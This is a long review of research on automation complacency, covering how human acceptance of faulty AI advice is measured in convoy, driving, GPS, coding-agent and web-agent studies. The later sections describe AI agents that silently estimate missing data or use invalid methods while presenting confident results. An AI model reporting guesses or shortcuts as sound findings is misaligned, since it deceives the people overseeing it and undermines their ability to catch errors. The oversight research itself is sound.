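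Ten of the 22 used a measure that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, and nine used its companion. *Relative AI reliance*, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains it, is the share of a person's wrong first answers that right advice corrects. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that survive wrong advice:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

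relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose a convoy participant named Ana had to choose a route before each of RoboLeader's 18 recommendations. On the 12 occasions when RoboLeader was right, Ana's first choice was wrong four times, and she switched to the right route on three of them. Her relative AI reliance is 3/4, or 75%. On the six occasions when it was wrong, Ana had chosen correctly four times and kept her choice only once, so her relative self-reliance is 1/4, or 25%. Another participant, Ben, had chosen correctly on only one of those six occasions and kept that choice:

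| When RoboLeader was wrong | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty recommendations accepted | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Right first choices | 4 | 1 |
| Right first choices given up | 3 | 0 |
| Relative self-reliance | 25% | 100% |

By the convoy count, Ana and Ben are equally complacent. Their first choices show that Ana knew enough to refuse the faulty advice but accepted it anyway, while Ben was already going to make the same mistake. Ben's perfect score for self-reliance is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a single decision. People who are bad at a task make few correct first choices, so the researcher has few chances to see whether they abandon them.

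Many studies still ignore this difference. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 of the 22 studies reported "over-reliance", which includes every wrong final answer that agrees with wrong advice, whether or not the person's first answer was right. Federico Cabitza and colleagues use the first answer, the advice and the final answer to measure what they call technology dominance. They sort the outcomes into helpful and harmful and compare the odds of each.

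Jovchevski and colleagues report an experiment by Rosbach and others in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, with and without an AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI's help, the expert adopted a recommendation that contradicted their independent assessment. In 38 of these cases the expert replaced a better estimate with a worse one, and in the other 29 the AI improved the result. A count of accepted errors would include only the 38, and so would miss the cases where changing to the AI's recommendation helped.

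In their used-car experiment, Matschak and colleagues found that greater trust in the AI went with more switches from right to wrong, but they found no comparable effect on switches from wrong to right. Extra trust seems to have increased the harm from relying on the AI without increasing the benefit.

Asking for an answer first has a serious drawback for the study of complacency, because it can reduce the complacency being measured. A complacent person accepts advice without forming an opinion, and the design requires an opinion before the advice appears. Convoy participants who had to choose a route first would have had to think about what command had told them, and some would have caught errors they would otherwise have accepted. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", techniques that make people think before accepting advice, among the few interventions that improved reliance.

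When advice is a number, researchers can measure partial acceptance. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues had 218 people rate the suitability of six job applicants after seeing each applicant's CV and an AI's score. For three applicants, the score was 40% too low. The researchers measured how far each rating was from the AI's score and from the true one. People moved away from the inaccurate scores, but they moved less if the AI explained them. With a yes-or-no count, the researchers would have had to classify someone who corrected half of the error as either complacent or careful.

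### Separating two kinds of loss

Relative self-reliance does not show whether Ana was unwise to give way. If RoboLeader is usually right when they disagree, giving way is good policy, even though she sometimes gives up a right answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) addresses this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of both the human's and the AI's predictions. The comparison separates what people lose by relying on the AI too much or too little from what they lose by relying on it in the wrong cases.

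Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 decisions, 50 about cases familiar to the person and 50 about unfamiliar ones. The person is right in 35 of the familiar cases and the AI in 15. In the unfamiliar cases, the AI is right 45 times and the person five. The person's best policy is to trust their own judgment in familiar cases and the AI's in unfamiliar ones, which gives 80 right decisions.

Now suppose the person follows the AI 80 times and gets 62 decisions right. The best way to follow it 80 times is to do so on all 50 unfamiliar cases and 30 of the familiar ones, which would give an expected 68 right decisions. Of the 18 lost decisions, 12 therefore come from following the AI too often and six from following it on the wrong cases. This split resembles the one between response bias and sensitivity, but it is measured in lost decisions, or in money if the decisions have prices.

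The framework assumes that people form their own prediction and also consult the AI's. This assumption is meant to exclude people who anchor on the recommendation without considering a prediction of their own, but those are the people a complacency researcher most wants to find.

### Is it complacent to stop checking a reliable aid?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a more basic objection in 2000. A person with several displays to watch can look at only one at a time. Even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears, so a missed fault does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often. Without that evidence, calling the operator complacent simply blames them. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation,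 quotes their warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate that standard for a flight simulation in which automation handles one of several tasks. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks and finds the way with the lowest penalty. Applied to results from an earlier experiment, it partly supported the usual account, because people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. If complacency had been the cause, experience with a reliable system should have made their monitoring worse.

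In the model, the automation's reliability also didn't change the best way to divide attention. If the same trade-offs apply in Parasuraman's flight simulation, people there were right not to watch the less reliable automation more closely than the more reliable one.

For recommendations, a simple calculation gives the standard. A check is worth making if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

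(1 − R) × share of errors that a check catches × cost of an error > cost of a check

Suppose a check takes two seconds and catches 90% of errors, and each accepted error wastes 60 seconds. If the aid is right 67% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.33 × 0.9 × 60, or about 18 seconds, far more than the two seconds it takes. If the aid is right 99% of the time, a check saves only 0.01 × 0.9 × 60, or about half a second. Checking saves time overall only if the aid is right less than about 96% of the time.

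If the 99% aid makes 1,000 recommendations, a person who never checks will accept all ten errors and lose 600 seconds. A person who checks every recommendation will catch nine of the ten errors but lose 2,060 seconds, nearly all of it spent checking. The person who never checks has therefore used the aid better, despite having the worst possible rate of incorrect acceptance.

Most of the experiments used aids that were wrong far more than 4% of the time, but checking them was worthwhile only if errors led to some loss. With the 67% aid, a two-second check stops being worthwhile once an error wastes less than about seven seconds. In the convoy experiment, participants lost no money by accepting a faulty route change, and as far as they knew it did the convoy no harm. Someone who stopped reading command's updates for that reason would have disobeyed the instructions, but would have saved effort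 without expecting any loss.

### Replies to the objection

The calculation assumes that the person knows the aid's reliability, which people usually learn by checking. Suppose an aid that was right 99% of the time last month is now right only 67% of the time, and its errors are not obvious afterwards. A person who checks one recommendation in 20 spends an average of a tenth of a second per recommendation and will typically discover an error after about 67 recommendations, by which time they will have accepted about 22 bad ones. A person who never checks may not find out at all. Occasional checks can therefore be worthwhile even when no single check would justify the time it takes, and someone who has stopped checking is complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard.

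Checking also quickly becomes worthwhile as the stakes rise. With the 99% aid, a two-second check is worthwhile once an error wastes more than about 222 seconds, which is less than four minutes. If the error is a missed tumour or a collision, even a long and tedious check is worthwhile. This objection is only to the numbers, not the method, so there may still be cases in which an expert should not check.

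Another reply is that some people have a duty to check, whatever the calculation gives. A doctor who skips the check saves time, but the patient is harmed by any error, and it may not be legitimate to add the two together. Jovchevski and colleagues defend such a duty for high-stakes decisions. They call it *weak* automation bias when people follow advice without consulting accessible evidence against it, and regard this as close to complacency and, where the stakes are high, as negligence. In *strong* automation bias, people consider the evidence but follow the advice anyway. They are then at fault for treating the system's advice as more authoritative than their own judgement, when their job was to exercise that judgement.

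Not all of the AutoCAMS errors fit clearly into the weak or the strong form. Students who never opened the necessary readings fit the weak form, and the student who reported the contradiction but still followed the aid fits the strong form. The four who opened every reading but could not correctly report what the readings had shown apparently looked at the evidence without paying attention to it.

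Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that strong bias can undermine a person's autonomy, because the person acts on contradictory beliefs. An example would be a convoy participant who believes that the fog has cleared but reroutes the convoy to avoid it. But a participant who thinks RoboLeader has a newer report holds no contradictory beliefs, and the experiments cannot distinguish between these two participants.

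The philosophers concede much to Moray and Inagaki. In their view, evidence is accessible only if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise the contradiction without unreasonable effort. If heavy workload or bad design makes the evidence inaccessible in practice, the resulting error is not automation bias. They also accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it clearly outperforms people at a task and people cannot verify its results in a reasonable amount of time.

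Jovchevski and colleagues are less generous to people who defer because they lack confidence in their own judgement. A reviewer had objected that such people may be acting rationally and are therefore not biased. The researchers reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, however unsure users are of themselves. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. An AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's data contain too few people with this kind of work, but defers because it has generally been accurate.

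The loan officer does seem to be at fault, but only because the AI has a known weakness that is relevant to this applicant. Without that knowledge, the objection would apply again. The pathologists are a harder case. Jovchevski and colleagues classify the 38 harmful switches as automation bias and the 29 helpful ones as good use of the system, although the experts may have been following the same policy each time. A split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance if switching was as likely to help as to harm. It is weak evidence that the experts trusted the AI too much, and no evidence that they reasoned worse in the 38 cases than in the 29.

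Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others, which gives them stronger support. Participants judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who had judged the other player "very likely" not to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice labelled as coming from an expert made no significant difference. Participants who cooperated after the AI-labelled advice had acted against a firm opinion they had already formed, so neither poor ability nor a failure to consider the evidence explains the change well.

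People may also accept advice that they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers in which many doubted that risk-assessment tools could reliably predict an offender's behaviour, but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. A judge who accepts an incorrect score for this reason may have read the whole file and seen the error, but reasonably concluded that following the score carried less risk of blame.

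## Do the results carry over to real roads and to people who supervise AI systems?

RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, and the simulation paused while a participant accepted or refused each route change. Participants used it for about an hour and a half, and accepting a bad route had no consequences for them. Few systems outside the laboratory work like this. A satellite-navigation device gives mostly good directions, and a car that steers itself turns the wheel without waiting for approval. People also get far more practice with real systems. Anthropic, which makes the programming tool Claude Code, reports that the tool's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

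These differences can have opposite effects on how much people check a system. Merritt and colleagues note that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, so people may check a system as poor as RoboLeader more than they would check a better one. But real danger should make people check more than they do in an experiment, much as payment and feedback led people to accept fewer wrong answers in the cognitive surrender experiments.

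The effect of expertise is harder to predict, because researchers have found complacency in experts as well as novices. *Understanding Is Key* (2018) examined railway signallers who used automation in their normal work. Signallers who intervened often differed from those who rarely did mainly in how well they understood the automation, not in how reliable or competent they thought it was. Those who understood it better and had more faith in it were more content to leave it unmonitored. They may have been complacent, or they may have known when checking was worthwhile. The study suggests that trust in real automation may differ fundamentally from trust in automation in the laboratory.

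### Satellite-navigation accidents

A real wrong direction that ends in an accident is the closest equivalent outside the laboratory to one planted in an experiment. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) systematically studied such cases in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*. The police departments and safety agencies they contacted had no suitable records, so they searched a news database for English-language stories published since 2010. They discarded opinion columns and duplicate reports, which left 158 separate incidents. Two coders trained in geography and computer science then classified each one.

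Fifty-two people died in these incidents, which included 90 crashes, 31 cases of people getting stuck or stranded, and 25 long detours. One group of skiers heading for La Plagne in the Alps arrived in Plagne, 715 km away. Of the incidents where the coders could tell, 78% involved people from outside the area. A woman who drove into a swamp said, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay."

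The most common technical cause was missing or wrong information about a road, which contributed to 64 incidents, or 53% of those with a known cause. The device lacked facts such as the road's width or surface in 30 of these incidents, and the height of a bridge in 17. Five involved traffic rules such as a ban on left turns, the same kind of error that Kennedy and Bliss included in their driving simulator.

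Drivers could have seen many of these problems through the windscreen, so many of the incidents look like incorrect acceptances. But the coders recorded what the device got wrong, and news stories rarely establish what the driver looked at. For example, a British family spent four days stranded on an unsealed road that heavy rain had turned to mud. They had thought the device was showing them a shortcut, so they may well have seen that the road was unusual and found a reason to take it anyway.

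Other incidents did not involve faulty advice. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. Another, driving at night, got an instruction to turn right where a motorway slip road ran beside a railway line, and turned onto the tracks. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half, so it would be wrong to attribute all 52 deaths to people accepting bad directions.

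Accident reports also cannot give a rate of incorrect acceptance. Nobody knows how many wrong directions the devices gave over the same years or how many drivers refused them, because newspapers don't report on drivers who stop in time. Newspapers may also favour fatal accidents. The 78% figure is hard to interpret too, because people probably use navigation devices more away from home, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

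Still, the reports describe drivers who had something to lose. Someone might accept a detour in a simulator because nothing depends on it, but that does not explain why a driver would follow directions into a swamp.

### Cars that act without asking

A partially automated car steers and controls its own speed, while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. If the car fails to detect a vehicle blocking a junction, it keeps driving without giving the driver a recommendation to accept or reject. A driver who does nothing has made an omission error but has not accepted any advice, so a count of incorrect acceptances would be zero however many hazards the driver missed. Researchers have to count missed hazards or measure how late drivers react instead.

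New Atlas's *Study shows automated cars make drivers complacent* describes one such experiment, by Eric Greenlee, Pat DeLucia and others. Sixty drivers sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. They knew the car could not safely handle certain hazards, such as vehicles stopped in a junction or sticking into their lane. They detected about 88% of these hazards in the first ten minutes, and their accuracy dropped by 7 to 21 percent over the whole drive.

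DeLucia's explanation is that people get used to the car doing the driving and become complacent. Another possibility is that monotonous driving with very little to do can itself reduce vigilance, as McWilliams and Ward (2021) argue in *Underload on the Road*. In Parasuraman's flight simulation, people caught failures efficiently when watching the meters was their only task. Greenlee's drivers also had little else to do, yet they got worse, which suggests that boredom was at least part of the problem.

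Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a study at Macquarie University in Australia that compared automated and manual driving over about six kilometres in a simulator. Participants using automation rated their awareness of the situation higher, but they travelled further before reacting to hazards. This was true both of hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and of surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

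The researchers attribute the delay to drivers paying less attention as they come to trust the car more. But reaction distance is an imperfect measure of attention, because a driver who sees the pedestrian at once may wait to find out whether the car will brake and so react late. The high self-ratings are easier to interpret. They show that drivers did not realize they were responding more slowly.

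Both of those experiments were short. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 people in two studies made the same 25-minute commute five times, a day or two apart. They had a tablet with a quiz and videos within reach. Before every drive, the experimenters reminded them that they had to monitor the car. Cameras tracked their eyes, and a warning began if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a stretch, or for ten seconds out of any 30.

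In the first study, the car handled traffic lights, pedestrians and road signs without difficulty. After this practice, it failed to respond properly to the traffic, although the display still showed the automation as active and no warning sounded. Across both studies, Nkusi and colleagues found the number of critical responses to such failures alarming. The eye-tracking system made sure that people looked towards the road regularly, but the AutoCAMS students showed that a person can look at the right thing without taking it in.

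In the second study, the car sometimes announced that it had reached a limit and switched itself off four seconds later. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that experiencing these limits kept drivers' trust more realistic, sustained their monitoring and improved their interventions. They had thought the opposite could happen, because drivers might have learned to wait for the announcement. The drivers being compared came from two separate studies, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

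### Approving an agent's commands

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task in many steps. Claude Code, for example, can edit a programmer's files and run commands on their computer. In its manual mode, it asks the user for permission first. This is the form of AI supervision most similar to the convoy task, because each request contains one proposal for the user to approve or refuse.

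According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. The company says most of the commands are probably safe and routine, but it takes such a high rate as a sign that many people click without reviewing each one.

The results may carry over, but the approval rate cannot show it. When nearly all proposed commands are safe, the rate almost entirely measures how people treat safe commands. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses only that command and approves 99.9%, while someone who never reads anything approves 100%. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 commands, at least 29 of them safe, and their decision on the dangerous one changes the rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

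Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they do not approve everything they see. However, the figure does not separate users who caught a mistake from those who may have rejected a sound plan because they preferred a different one. The 97% also leaves out every command that users have chosen not to see, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

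Anthropic tested whether people notice danger by planting dangerous commands in a coding study. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the planted command 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of those shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

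Most of the earlier experiments did not test errors this rare. Some of these testers had approved dozens of harmless commands before they saw the only harmful one. If that long run of safe prompts caused the fall from 17% to 5%, experiments with a system that errs a third of the time overestimate how well people monitor a more reliable one. But people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who saw the harmful command late may have included more careless people to begin with.

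The 13.6% figure also calls for some caution. The testers worked in a study environment with none of their own files at risk, and some may have approved a command they would have refused on their own computer. Anthropic does not report how many could recognise the command as dangerous if asked to judge it. It also published the result in an announcement that it was replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review the prompts badly. Even so, the rate is so low that these factors would need to have had a large effect to explain it.

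In normal use, people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. The Decoder reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions, while the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users therefore look more complacent if judged by approvals but more attentive if judged by interruptions. They may have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something seems wrong. Neither rate shows how often users needed to intervene.

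### Finding faults in finished work

Programmers more often judge what an agent has produced than the individual commands it runs. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well they do this in *Looks Fine to Me*. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible fault, which made an automatic check fail and display a comment about the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent fault, which the check did not catch. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, and they could read, edit and test the code themselves.

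In the billing task, for example, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the faulty code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which there was a usable result, or 39%. The researchers had recorded what people typed, tested and asked the agent, so they could trace where the other 43 went wrong:

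| How far the participant got | Unresolved faults |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one present | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Only six of the 43 came from people who did no checking of their own. Another four came from people who had found the fault, so they can hardly have been complacent about it. The largest group checked something that could not have revealed the problem. This was less of a problem in AutoCAMS, where students had been trained on which readings would confirm or refute a diagnosis, whereas a programmer has to work out what might be wrong before knowing what to look at. Asking the agent to "check the code" is a weak form of verification.

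Programming ability also mattered, with the six beginners resolving 17% of the silent faults and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The share of faults resolved ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest. Confidence was a poor guide to success, since in 34 of the 43 failures participants rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

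After three tasks, the experimenters showed everyone their results. People resolved 28% of silent faults before this feedback and 51% after it. They did extra checks about as often (92% of the time before and 91% after) but recognised the fault more often, so a record of whether people checked would not have shown the improvement. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that searches the web and reports an answer. In their first study, 12 employees of a technology company asked it, among other things, how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. Another participant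 saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

In the second study, 12 people judged an agent's answers to finished tasks, and two-thirds of the answers were wrong. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so easier tasks could explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the process seemed reasonable or that they would have done the same. The explanations on the traffic maps may have reassured people similarly.

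A third study tested a new display based on the list of requirements and assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

### How long a failure keeps people alert

*Learning From the Slips of Others* describes the *first failure effect*, the idea that the first error a person sees strongly influences how they treat the system afterwards. In AutoCAMS, a single early wrong diagnosis made students check more for up to two hours.

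Two newer studies suggest a shorter effect. In the driving experiment in *How Can I Trust You?*, 20 people trusted the automation less after it first failed, but their trust had already begun to recover ten seconds after a second failure ended. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between.

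Those 11 results came from only six people, so the drop from 50% to 9% may exaggerate how quickly caution fades. Trust can also recover without people checking less. But the effect might plausibly last longer in AutoCAMS, because students there dealt with similar faults repeatedly and could learn from a wrong diagnosis what to watch for. Each programming task was different, so a failure in one gave people a reason to be suspicious of the next but didn't help them know where to look.

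### Where supervising an agent stops resembling the route task

A convoy participant could judge each route change by itself, but an agent's actions depend on one another, and a command that looks harmless may rest on a mistake made twenty steps earlier. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a conscientious approver would have to judge each decision as an expert would, anticipate side effects, follow the plan, and remember what the agent has already done. This can take a lot of reading. In an example from Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Someone who approves the answer without reading all the messages has checked less than they could have, but perhaps no less than the situation required.

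It can also be unclear whether the person has accepted an error. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory where an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then combine the averages. Instead it used one fly to represent the whole group, and by luck the final figures were close enough to pass. A scientist who approved them would have accepted a correct number produced by an invalid method. This ambiguity could not arise in the route task, where each detour was either right or wrong.

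Acceptance of faulty recommendations is even harder to measure in conversations with a chatbot. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that there may be no single moment at which a user accepts or refuses anything. People ask, revise and ask again. They may adopt an argument but reject its conclusion, or use a text that is only partly correct. For advice about a career or a relationship, there may be no correct answer to compare it with.

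When there is an error, the supervisor may be unable to recognise it. In the same biology laboratory, an agent could shift every label by one video frame when it moved data between two programming languages, because one counts from zero and the other from one. The code ran and the graph looked normal. A researcher who accepts the graph may have evidence against it somewhere in the files, but to call that researcher complacent, we would have to say how much searching was reasonable.

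Doctors who review notes drafted by AI are in a better position to catch errors, because they took part in the conversation the note describes. *For the record*, a 2026 review of such systems, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is far better than the results with coding agents. Doctors still have particular trouble with omissions, because everything in the note may be true and they have to notice what is missing.

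Real systems are not always more reliable than RoboLeader. In a survey of British general practitioners, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of those using AI note-takers said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation, and 41% said they corrected nearly all of it. Like the convoy participants, these doctors get frequent reminders to check, though they can report only the errors they noticed.
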